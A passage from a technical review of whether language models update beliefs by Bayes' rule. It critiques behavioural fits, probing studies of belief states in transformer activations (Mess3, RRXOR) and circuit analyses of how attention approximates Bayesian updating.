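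Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, extended the idea to die rolls and numbers drawn from a bell curve, with a sudden change at step 51. They flattened the old posterior by raising it to the power *γ* before each update. The KL divergence between the models' predictions and the best-fitting filter was typically under 13% of what they call the total error, so they conclude that the models update in a principled way and merely forget. However, the rest of that total is the divergence between the filter and the truth, which is large for any filter just after a sudden change. The models' divergence from the filter can therefore be a small share of the total even if the filter describes the models poorly.

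Zhang and colleagues also evaluated the fit on the same sequences they used to choose *γ*. They did not allow values above 1, so the fit could detect forgetting but not excessive reliance on early evidence. These tests also cannot distinguish a fixed tendency to forget from a sensible response to change, because a Bayesian who thought the coin might have been swapped would discount old flips too.

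### When almost any answer looks Bayesian

A researcher who chooses the prior after seeing a model's answer can make any single answer strictly between 0 and 1 consistent with Bayes' rule. Dividing the reported odds by the likelihood ratio gives the prior odds needed. In the example above, 1.6 divided by 2.56 gives prior odds of 0.625, or a probability of 0.385. Tempering the evidence or applying a discount can also reproduce the answer with the prior left at 0.5. If the prior, the tempering and the discount can all be adjusted for each model and prompt, a good fit is very weak evidence that the model follows Bayes' rule.

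The fit becomes informative if the researcher estimates the parameters from one set of prompts and uses them unchanged to predict responses to others, such as prompts with longer sequences, different stated priors or a coin whose bias never changes. These predictions should also be more accurate than those of simpler rules, such as repeating the latest outcome or using the observed frequency.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) took some of these precautions in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. People and language models pressed four buttons and then had to name the biased one, which showed red 90% of the time, while the others showed red 50% of the time. The researchers fitted a statistical model to these choices, with a memory parameter that can favour either early or recent evidence, and confirmed that their fitting method could recover known parameters from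 simulated games. On held-out choices, the fitted model beat a baseline that used only how often each participant made each choice in all 38 cases, though this baseline ignores the evidence and is easy to beat.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, provide a way to test the discounted account on different prompts. They distinguish what a belief predicts from its weight, the number of new observations it is worth. After one head in two tosses or 20 heads in 40, a Bayesian with a uniform prior predicts heads with probability 0.5. One more head raises the first prediction to 0.6 and the second only to 0.512. To measure weight, they gave models old evidence with a proportion *π* of heads, then *m* new tosses with a proportion *κ*, and fitted

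$$p = c + a\pi + S\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

For a Bayesian, *w*, the weight given to the old tosses, equals their number. In Llama-3.1-8B's next-toss predictions, 64 old tosses counted only as much as 17 when 16 new ones followed. That corresponds to a *γ*, the share of the old estimate kept after each new toss, of about 0.96. Gupta and colleagues fitted a *γ* of 0.47 to the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which would leave only a few millionths of the old estimate after 16 new tosses. The two experiments used different prompts, and only one changed the coin midway, but a discount that varies this much is not a fixed property of the model.

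The layout also mattered. When Li and colleagues added the 16 new tosses to the end of the original line instead of starting a new one, they had no effect on Llama's prediction. A discounted filter would have given those tosses the most weight.

Li and colleagues then compared a full record of 64 tosses with a summary of its heads and tails. If the coin's bias is fixed, the two are equivalent, so each should count as 64 tosses of evidence. Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the record counted as 20 to 53 tosses and the summary as 9 to 151, and the largest models were no closer to 64. The error had no consistent direction, so it does not fit the distrust of summaries that a Bayesian might have. When the record and the summary led to nearly the same estimate, new tosses moved the estimate further after the summary in four of the six models tested, and further after the record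 in one. They suggest that the models keep no count of the evidence and re-estimate the answer from the text each time.

### Checking a model against itself

Outside artificial tasks, researchers can compare a model's updates with its own likelihoods. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this with everyday propositions. In one example, the hypotheses are that the speaker's favourite author is Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. For hypotheses *c*₁ and *c*₂ and evidence *x*, they calculated

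$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}} = \log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the model's updates and the updates that Bayes' rule requires, calculated here over 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and conversation history. The gradient measures how much the model updates for each unit of required update.

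| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.0 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.3 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.8 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 |

Larger models were more coherent, and the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the parameter count. None of the models were instruction-tuned, and all were much smaller than today's leading models.

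Because the formula subtracts the model's own prior, a poor prior does not lower the score. But the score is a correlation, so it does not measure the size of the updates. A model that always updated by half the correct amount would still score a perfect 1, and the error would show only in the gradient, which would be 0.5. All the tested models updated by less than half the amount their own likelihoods implied.

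*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which applies the coefficient to beliefs in games, describes it as a measure of self-consistency, so a model with badly wrong likelihoods can still score well. The likelihood prompts put the author before the reading preference and the posterior prompts reverse that order, so Imran and colleagues are in effect testing whether the model's probabilities are consistent across the two orders. A model could score fairly well just by giving higher probability to phrases that often occur together, without a separate step that weighs evidence.

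### Using what the model has inferred

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tracked the beliefs of seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, through conversations. In the coin task, the models saw one flip per turn for 100 turns and made a prediction after each. The larger models distinguished the biases more clearly, but their predictions were often too close to 0 or 1. The smaller models' predictions tended to stay too close to the middle. These results are consistent with larger models having higher coherence coefficients, which are correlations and so need not fall when predictions overshoot.

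In another task, each model saw a person's ratings of 50 anonymised films, inferred which of four types the person belonged to, and predicted their rating of another film. The error scale ran from 0, a perfect match with the Bayesian distribution, to 100, the greatest possible distance. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the error about the type fell from 61.4 to 45.4, while the error about the rating rose from 28.1 to 53.0. Some of the rating error may come from the design. The prompt gave only each type's average ratings, while the Bayesian reference used the full distributions, so even a model certain of the type would not know how much that type's ratings varied. However, telling a model which type it had inferred improved some rating predictions, so at least some models were not making full use of their own inferences.

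Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured what such failures cost in decisions. Let *p\** be the true posterior, *p̂* the model's reported probability and *L* the expected loss of an action. If *a\** is the best action, *a*(*p̂*) the best one according to the reported probability and *â* the one the model chose, then

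$$\underbrace{L(\hat a, p^*) - L(a^*, p^*)}_{\text{total regret}} = \underbrace{L(a(\hat p), p^*) - L(a^*, p^*)}_{\text{belief loss}} + \underbrace{L(\hat a, p^*) - L(a(\hat p), p^*)}_{\text{optimisation residual}}$$

Suppose treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds 0.7, and the true probability is 0.75. A model that reports 0.65 and withholds treatment has a belief loss, while one that reports 0.75 and still withholds it has an optimisation residual. A model that reports 0.95 and treats has neither, although its probability is the least accurate of the three, because the error does not change the decision.

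Researchers tested current models on tables of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features. With reasoning enabled, GPT-5.5 and several other models had no regret with zero or one feature. As features were added, the first kind of loss to appear in the models that had done perfectly on these easy cases was belief loss. GPT-5.5 without reasoning had large optimisation residuals even on the easy cases. When given the correct probability, it picked the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time.

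Sun and colleagues list several possible causes of belief loss, including a wrong prior, a wrong update, missed information and poor elicitation. The measure does not distinguish a wrong prior from a wrong update. Their reference assumed that only the number of active features mattered. Belief loss fell when they recalculated the reference to let the identity of each feature matter, so some of the apparent error may instead have come from models making a different assumption about the data.

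They also trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Rewarding accurate probabilities made the models' reported probabilities more accurate but did not necessarily improve their decisions. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions without making the reported probabilities more accurate.

### Bayes' rule written out

When a model answers immediately, it produces its first answer token in one forward pass, a single run through the layers. A reasoning model writes intermediate text first. After seeing heads, heads, tails, it might write that the odds of the 0.8 coin start at 1, rise to 1.6 and then 2.56, and fall to 1.024, giving a probability of 0.506. This is sequential updating, with each posterior written in the text for later steps to use.

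Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, measured how much reasoning helps. Their prompts described eight invented classes of protein and gave a prior, the probabilities of different measurements, and the results of up to six experiments. Because the prompt supplied the prior and everything needed to calculate the likelihoods, a missing or different prior could not explain the errors. All five open models departed substantially from the exact posterior when they answered without reasoning. The three that supported reasoning came close when they used it, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

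In a harder version, the likelihoods had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but when it had no way to run one, it sometimes made up the results. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and nearly matched the reference. The model set up the problem correctly, and the program did most of the inference.

In Guiomar and colleagues' button task, more reasoning reduced the loss from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points across eight models, but it reduced the loss from choosing the wrong buttons to sample by only 3.0 points. The fitted memory parameter also moved closer to perfect accumulation of evidence.

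Writing out intermediate steps can change a model's answer. When Qwen3-8B gave its estimate directly, the estimate hardly followed a record of 64 tosses, with a slope of 0.20 where 1 would be perfect. After it counted the heads in writing, the slope was 0.96. Li and colleagues found that three larger models that reasoned before answering gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the prompt contained a record of the tosses or a summary. The answers followed the written totals even when the models had miscounted, which suggests that the models were using those totals.

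That evidence concerns the text, which does not show how the network produced each line. The network could produce "2.56" by multiplying, recalling a familiar product or copying a worked example, and the line would look the same. Guiomar and colleagues also caution that written reasoning can differ from the process that produced the answer. Writing is also not always necessary, since Qwen3.8-27B's direct estimates followed the record with a slope of 0.97.

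A model that can follow Bayes' rule in its written answers can also follow other rules. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that large models can imitate several updating rules on request, including Grether's, yet deviate from Bayesian behaviour when told to update by Bayes' rule. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports about a hidden fact, three from each of two sources, with each report 65% reliable. In one condition, the reports' errors were independent, so all six should have received full weight, but the researchers told the models to count only the earliest report from each source.

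When told to use a rule less accurate than Bayes' rule, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched it to within 0.001 in all 744 cases. The instruction raised their mean squared distance from the exact posterior by 0.044, which is almost exactly the rule's own error, so their answers without the instruction must have been almost exact.

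## Reading beliefs from a model's activations

A model's answers, and any reasoning it writes out, leave open what the network computes on the way to each token. Researchers can study this with linear probes like those in the wind-tunnel experiments. To fit one for belief states, they run the model on sequences whose exact belief states they can calculate, and record the activation vector *a*ᵢ for each sequence. They then choose a matrix *W* and a vector *c* that minimise

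$$\sum_i \lVert b_i - (W a_i + c) \rVert^2$$

where *b*ᵢ is the exact belief state. Finally they apply the same map to sequences they left out of the fit. They usually report the mean squared error or R², the share of the variation in the exact beliefs that the probe accounts for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and a probe that always guessed the average belief would score 0. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

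### A fractal in 64 dimensions

Shai and colleagues applied this method to a small transformer trained on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the symbol matching its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other symbols with probability 0.075.

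Before seeing any symbols, an observer gives each of the three states a probability of one third. After an A, the belief state is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A raises the first probability to 0.975. If the second symbol is a B instead, the belief state becomes (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). Because the three probabilities add up to one, every belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each symbol maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy nearer to one corner. The next symbol does the same to the copies, so the possible belief states form a fractal.

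The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues ran it on every sequence that fits in its ten-symbol window and fitted a probe to the residual stream after the last layer. The probe's outputs reproduced the fractal in fine detail, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

Several controls show that the probe did not create the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually as the transformer trained, and the probe's error fell as the transformer's predictions improved. A probe fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the data so that each activation vector was paired with the wrong belief state, the probe mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

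However, a network that predicts Mess3 well could hardly avoid having this information in its last layer. If *η*ₖ is the current probability of state *k*, the probability that the next symbol is the one matching that state is

$$P(\text{next symbol} = k) = 0.114 + 0.659\,\eta_k$$

Anyone who knows the predictions can therefore work out the belief state, and the transformer computes its predictions from the same vector that the probe reads. The experiment does show that this vector holds the beliefs in a linearly readable form. It could have held the logarithms of the predictions without doing so, because the output step applies an exponential function to get probabilities.

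### Different beliefs with the same prediction

In the second process, different beliefs can lead to the same prediction for the next bit. RRXOR, short for Random-Random-XOR, repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Suppose two observers both know that a cycle has just begun, and one sees a 0 while the other sees a 1. Both consider 0 and 1 equally likely for the next bit. If it is a 0, the first observer is certain that the bit after it will be 0, and the second is certain that it will be 1. An observer who starts without knowing the position in the cycle can pass through 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit.

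In the transformer trained on RRXOR, a linear probe could not recover the belief states from any single layer. Shai and colleagues recovered them only by concatenating the residual-stream vectors from all the layers. They then measured the distance between each pair of belief states in the probe's output. Distances between the exact beliefs explained these measured distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions.

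This goes beyond matching outputs, because next-bit predictions alone would not distinguish many of the 36 states. The network kept them apart, presumably because the differences matter for later bits. But the figure of 0.95 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shai and colleagues fitted the probe to belief states. The joined vector also has at least 256 numbers, and if activations cluster by belief state, a linear map with that many inputs can usually send 36 clusters to any chosen positions. The separation of the states is therefore better evidence than the exact distances.

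The layers also affect what "holding a belief" means here, because no part of the network reads the joined vector in one step. Shai and colleagues suggest that the network can drop distinctions before the output step if the next prediction doesn't need them, which would explain why the last layer lacks them. Later positions can still use attention to retrieve what earlier layers computed.

### Several hidden processes at once

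Ordinary text depends on many unseen factors, such as the topic and the speaker. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied how a network stores beliefs about several such factors at once. They ran five processes in parallel, three of them versions of Mess3, and combined the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens, with nothing in the token to mark the separate outputs.

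An observer tracking five processes with three states each could keep a joint belief, which assigns a probability to every combination of states. That takes 3⁵ = 243 numbers, of which 242 can vary because they must sum to 1. But if the processes are independent given the tokens, a separate belief about each process gives the same information with only ten numbers, two per process. For example, if one coin has a 0.7 probability of being biased and another, independent coin has a 0.4 probability, the probability that both are biased is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the observer can calculate it instead of storing it.

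Covering 95% of the variation in the network's activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. A joint belief about all five processes would have needed 135. Linear maps recovered the beliefs about each process from the activations, and the directions used for different processes were nearly at right angles to each other.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which carry no evidence about any of the processes. An observer who can't tell which tokens are random has to allow for each token's five pieces of evidence being either all real or all meaningless. This makes the five beliefs correlated, so storing them separately loses information. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, although with more noise they later used more dimensions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues conclude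 that transformers have a bias towards factored representations, even when these make predictions worse.

Like the Mess3 experiment, this one can't show that the network stores more than its next prediction requires. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues state that each process's belief corresponds one-to-one to the prediction for its part of the next token. Without noise, the output step alone also favors keeping the parts separate, because the log-probability of a token is then a sum of five terms, one for each process. The result is therefore about how the network arranges predictive information.

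### From artificial symbols to text

Exact posteriors aren't available for ordinary text, so one workaround is to plant a hidden variable in text that looks natural. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 passages while adding one of eight unrelated directions to its activations at each token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one lasted about 20 tokens on average before changing to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea used Gemma's word probabilities under each direction to calculate the exact posterior over the eight directions, then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

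A linear probe on the new transformer predicted the exact posterior with an R² of 0.49. The probe's top choice was the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with access to Gemma's probabilities. R² was low for a transformer trained on text without the planted variable, but it reached 0.41 for one trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven. Tracking the direction would improve that second transformer's predictions, but its training text had no ring to learn. Most of the 0.49 therefore comes from recognising the active direction in recent text, and only the remaining 0.08 could reflect knowledge of how the variable moves. This gap disappeared in the text before the direction first changed, where knowing the ring doesn't help.

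In a general-purpose model, nobody knows in advance which variables to look for. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched one layer of Gemma-2-9B without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Levinson grouped 16,384 features and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, as beliefs over three or more possibilities would. Thirteen groups qualified, and so did three random groups assembled for comparison.

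Such a shape can appear without any belief if each feature covers a different part of some underlying scale. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the group. It did in five of the thirteen groups, either near the corners, in the interior or in both places, and in none of the random groups. With only three random groups, this contrast is weak. If five of the sixteen groups had passed for reasons unrelated to how they were formed, all three random groups would still have had a 29% chance of failing. A position also combines several features, so predicting better than one feature shows that more than one matters, but not that the coordinates are probabilities.

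Levinson also pushed activations towards particular corners and had another model judge whether the text changed accordingly. The highest score, 0.419, came from a group that seemed to follow grammatical person and had also passed the prediction test near the corners. But the random groups scored up to 0.358. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and notes that there is not yet any text with reliable labels for such variables.

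### An axis that follows uncertainty

In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), who also built the Bayesian wind tunnels, looked for a simpler quantity, entropy, in larger models. Attention outputs in the small transformers had lain along a curve ordered by entropy, and they searched for a similar pattern in Pythia, Phi-2, Llama-3.2-1B and the Mistral family. They collected the last layer's value vectors, which attention mixes together, and found the direction along which these varied most. The table gives the share of variation in the two main directions, and the correlation between position on the first and the entropy of the model's next-token prediction.

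| Model | Share, mixed prompts | Share, maths prompts | Correlation, mixed | Correlation, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99.7% | 99.9% | −0.32 | −0.14 |
| Phi-2 | 60.6% | 63.5% | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.4% | 73.6% | 0.59 | −0.51 |

The signs are arbitrary, since either end of an axis can count as positive. Agarwal and colleagues expected prompts from a single domain to bring the models closer to the wind tunnels. Llama's value vectors did become more concentrated, but in all three models the correlation with entropy was weaker on maths prompts than on mixed ones. The paper also reports some of the shares inconsistently. For Pythia-410M on mixed prompts, the first direction's share of the variation is about 80% in one passage and 12% to 25% in another.

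In another experiment, the researchers used prompts with up to eight words labelled positive or negative, for which they could calculate a posterior. Position on the main axis correlated with the entropy of that posterior, with absolute values of 0.65 to 0.80. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the labels among the words, and they interpret this as a sign that the axis responds to the evidence in the prompt. But their formula for the posterior depends only on the number of labels of each kind, which shuffling doesn't change, so shuffling should not have affected an axis that followed this posterior.

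Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether Pythia-410M depends on the axis. If *v* is a value vector and *u* is a vector of length one along the axis, they replaced *v* with

$$\tilde v = v - (v \cdot u)\,u$$

which deletes the part of *v* that lies along *u*. Doing this in five layers at once reduced the correlation between axis position and predictive entropy from 0.27 to 0.07. That drop is close to guaranteed, because the cut removes the very component being measured. The more informative result is that the model's predictions stayed almost exactly as close to the Bayesian answers as before, with a change of less than 1%. Deleting a random direction instead left the entropy pattern intact and slightly improved the predictions.

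The researchers conclude that the axis is a "representational trace" of inference and does not carry it out. Even if Pythia had depended on the axis, entropy could not have been its posterior, because different posteriors can have the same entropy.

### When the probe does the work

A probe can compute a belief that the system itself never computes. For example, a linear probe could predict the log-odds of the 0.8 coin exactly from the two counters in the coin-counting table program. The probe's weights would encode the likelihoods used in Bayes' rule, but the program doesn't contain those weights.

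Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its nearly identical accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity.

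*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need such baselines but objects to this design. It points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but the control task always gives it the same label. The control therefore leaves out the part of the problem that depends on context.

Shuffled labels play a similar role for belief states. Dai and colleagues also used them when probing pretrained language models for beliefs about hidden Markov data. Shuffling can expose a probe flexible enough to fit anything, but it doesn't show whether the belief is already easy to calculate from the input. In Mess3, the latest symbol alone accounts for at least 60% of the variation in the exact belief states. Given only that symbol, each state's probability is either 0.85 or 0.075, which gives a variance of 0.133, and the variance of a belief about one of three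 equally common states can't exceed 0.222. An R² of 0.6 would therefore show only that the network retained its last input.

An untrained network is a stricter comparison, since it passes along information about recent symbols without having learned anything. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) trained 15 transformers on hidden Markov data until their predictions were nearly optimal. Linear probes recovered the exact beliefs with an R² of 0.925 on easy processes, 0.849 on medium ones and 0.777 on hard ones. But probes on the trained networks did not reliably beat probes on an untrained transformer, and a baseline that used only the last four tokens did as well or better. This objection applies less to the Mess3 result, because the probe's error fell as the network trained.

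### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can read a quantity from a network's activations even when the network's task doesn't require it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to classify whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences with up to about 83% accuracy, almost the same as for networks trained on all tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, still above the 50% expected by chance.

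In a simpler test, the networks compared the first letters of two strings, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. The inserted letter was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information. Similarly, finding belief states in a network's activations, including those of the Mess3 network, does not show that the network uses them. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reuses the Mess3 network and notes that Shai and colleagues did not test whether the directions they recovered had any causal effect.

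Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can mean more than a positive one, but a failed linear probe for belief states shows only that the information isn't linearly available at the place probed. A linear probe for probabilities would score imperfectly on a network that stored log-odds, and anyone who checked the layers one at a time would have thought the RRXOR beliefs were absent. A linear probe's score is therefore a lower bound on what the activations contain.

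Curved representations cause a similar problem. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (*The Shape of Beliefs*, 2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from bell curves with different means. The activations for different means lay along a curve. Nine linear probes, one for each mean, identified the correct mean with 87% accuracy using the earliest layer and 99% using the last. But a probe trained to distinguish means of 300 and 350 became less accurate the further the test means were from that range. A single linear map for the whole range would have understated what the model had inferred.

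### A posterior without its calculation

Even if the model uses a belief, it could have computed that belief in several ways. After A and then B, the exact belief state in Mess3 is (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). A network could compute this by updating its belief after the A, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), or by combining both symbols at once. With only ten symbols in the window, it might also have learned a good approximation that uses neither method. A probe on the last layer would give the same three numbers in each case. Shai and colleagues say they did not test for a circuit that carries out Bayesian updates. Later work has examined how attention builds the Mess3 pattern.

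Finding the belief after A in the activations doesn't show that the network updates sequentially. A transformer trained to predict every symbol needs that belief at the position of the A to predict what comes next, so a probe will find it there whether or not the network uses it to compute the belief after B.

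## What the trained circuits compute

To find out how a network computes a belief, researchers compare its weights and intermediate activations with the steps of a candidate algorithm. They have done this in most detail for Mess3, the three-state process whose belief states Shai and colleagues found in the residual stream.

### A separate correction for each symbol

Exact updating on a hidden Markov model is recursive, because the effect of each symbol depends on what the observer believed before seeing it. A head in the first attention layer can't work this way. It takes a weighted sum of vectors from the current and earlier positions, and each of those vectors reflects only the symbol at its own position. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, derived a form of belief updating that fits this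 limit:

$$b_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\,P(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\,\big]$$

*S_d* is the hidden state at position *d*, and *z_s* is the symbol at position *s*. The stationary distribution, *π*, gives the share of time the process spends in each state over the long run, so it is the observer's belief before seeing any symbols. Each bracketed term is the correction to this belief that one symbol would justify if the observer had seen no others.

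Suppose the process stays in its state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15, so each step multiplies any departure from equal probabilities by 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. Suppose also that each state emits its own symbol with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. A single A raises the probability of state A from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. That correction shrinks to 0.147 after one step and 0.081 after two. After three As, the starting probability plus the three corrections is 0.333 + 0.267 + 0.147 + 0.081, or about 0.83.

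An exact observer also reaches 0.6 after the first A. The state may then have moved, so the probability falls to 0.48 before the next symbol. After the second A, the observer multiplies 0.48 by 0.6 and the remaining 0.52 by 0.2, then rescales to get 0.735.

| Symbols seen | State A, by the sum | State A, exact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| A, A | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| A, A, A | 0.827 | 0.788 |
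| A, B | 0.347 | 0.316 |
| A, repeated forever | 0.926 | 0.818 |

In the exact calculation, the first three As raise the probability by 0.267, 0.255 and 0.234, because each A is less informative than the one before. The sum adds 0.267 for every A, so it is too high after a long run of them. With the more informative symbols that Shai and colleagues used, the sum after two As is 1.29, which can't be a probability, while the exact belief is 0.975.

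(The main text of the paper also writes the correction in a form that rescales each row of a matrix separately, which would give 0.52 instead of 0.60 after one A. The figures above use the version in its appendix, which agrees with the definition in words. For Mess3, the choice changes the size of the predicted pattern but not its shape.)

### Checking the formula against the weights

Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3 and compared them with the formula. If a head computes this sum, its attention to a symbol should fall by a factor of 0.55 with each further step, whatever the symbols are. Its value vectors, which carry the information that attention adds up, should point towards the three corners of the belief triangle, one for each symbol. The trained networks showed both patterns.

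A head's attention weights must add up to one at every position, so the second position gives the first an unusually large weight. Under the formula, the first value vector should then be shorter than the rest to keep the correction the right size, and it was.

The activations after attention formed a fractal that closely matched the formula and looked quite different from the exact beliefs. The researchers found it by plotting the activations along the directions in which they varied most. In the example above, the top two directions accounted for 89% of the variation. The match is better evidence than a probe fitted to the expected answer, because the researchers did not use the formula to find those directions. They did sometimes rotate the plots slightly to line up with it.

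A more demanding test used processes whose state tends to change. If the state always moves to one of the other two states, each with probability 0.5, the factor becomes −0.5. Observing an A then makes state A more likely now but less likely at the next step, where its probability is 0.2. The corrections alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce them. The formula implies the network needs two heads with opposite value vectors. Networks with one head captured the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse, while networks with two heads developed this arrangement.

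The fit was close when states emitted their own symbol with probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and it got gradually worse outside that range. The input vectors at the first two positions pointed in the opposite direction to the one predicted, and the researchers could not explain why. Simplex (2025), the research organisation where two of the researchers work, says the theory works well for these activations, "though not perfectly".

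After attention, the feed-forward part of the layer turns the approximate pattern into something close to the exact belief states. It works on each position separately, so it has to correct the sum without further information from the other positions. This is possible in principle because, in the example, no two sequences of the same length have the same sum. The researchers describe the change as a smooth stretching and compressing but have no formula for it. The feed-forward part may carry out a recognisable correction, such as reducing the effect of repeated symbols, or it may have learned a mapping from sums to answers that works only on inputs like those in training. In the published version, Piotrowski and colleagues also report that later layers refine the beliefs in deeper networks.

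### When symbols matter only in combination

The same formula fails on RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. *Constrained belief updates and geometric structures*, a follow-up paper, applied the formula to this process and found that every correction from an earlier position was zero.

This is because a single earlier bit gives no information about the current state. Suppose an observer sees a 0 without knowing its place in the cycle. If the 0 was the first random bit, the second is equally likely to match it or not, so the third could still be either value. If it was the second bit, the third comes next, and a new cycle begins whatever its value. If it was the third bit, the next bit is random. So one step later, the observer who saw the 0 has the same belief as one who saw nothing. Only combinations of bits help identify the state, and a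 sum of separate corrections for each bit leaves those combinations out.

The follow-up's four-layer transformer nevertheless reached 89% of optimal performance, measured by loss. Attention decayed with distance in the last layer instead of the first, and the value vectors clustered only loosely by symbol. These findings are preliminary, but the network must be doing something the formula doesn't describe. Piotrowski and colleagues' algorithm is therefore well supported for Mess3, but it is not a general account of how transformers track hidden states.

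### Regression: several routes to one answer

In regression tasks, the prompt contains pairs of inputs *x* and outputs *y*, and the network has to predict the output for a new input. The true relation is *y* = *w* · *x* plus noise, with unknown coefficients *w*. If the prior over *w* is a bell curve centred on zero and the noise also follows a bell curve, the mean of the posterior is

$$\hat w = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

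where *X* holds the inputs, *I* is the identity matrix and *λ* is the variance of the noise divided by that of the prior. Statisticians know this formula as ridge regression and often use it without mentioning a prior, as a way of keeping coefficients small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes both that ridge regression is the posterior mean in this setting and that gradient descent approximates it step by step. Gradient descent repeatedly moves an estimate in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

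Suppose there is one coefficient to estimate and two examples, in which an input of 1 gave 2 and an input of 2 gave 3. With *λ* = 1, the formula gives 8/(5 + 1) = 1.333. Other procedures reach the same answer through different intermediate values.

| Procedure | Estimates along the way | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge formula | none | 1.333 |
| Sequential Bayesian updating | 1.000 | 1.333 |
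| Gradient descent, step size 0.1 | 0.800, 1.120, 1.248, ... | approaches 1.333 |

The Bayesian calculation also gives the posterior variance, which is 1/6 if the noise has variance 1. Gradient descent on the estimate never computes this variance, and a network that outputs only its best guess doesn't need it. Showing that the network's output matches the posterior mean therefore can't show whether it used Bayes' rule.

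Early work showed that a transformer could follow more than one of these routes. Von Oswald and colleagues (2022) gave weights with which one layer of linear attention, a simplified form without the usual rescaling of weights, performs one step of gradient descent. Starting from an estimate of zero with step size *η*, one step predicts

$$\hat y = \eta \sum_i (x_i \cdot x_{\text{new}})\, y_i$$

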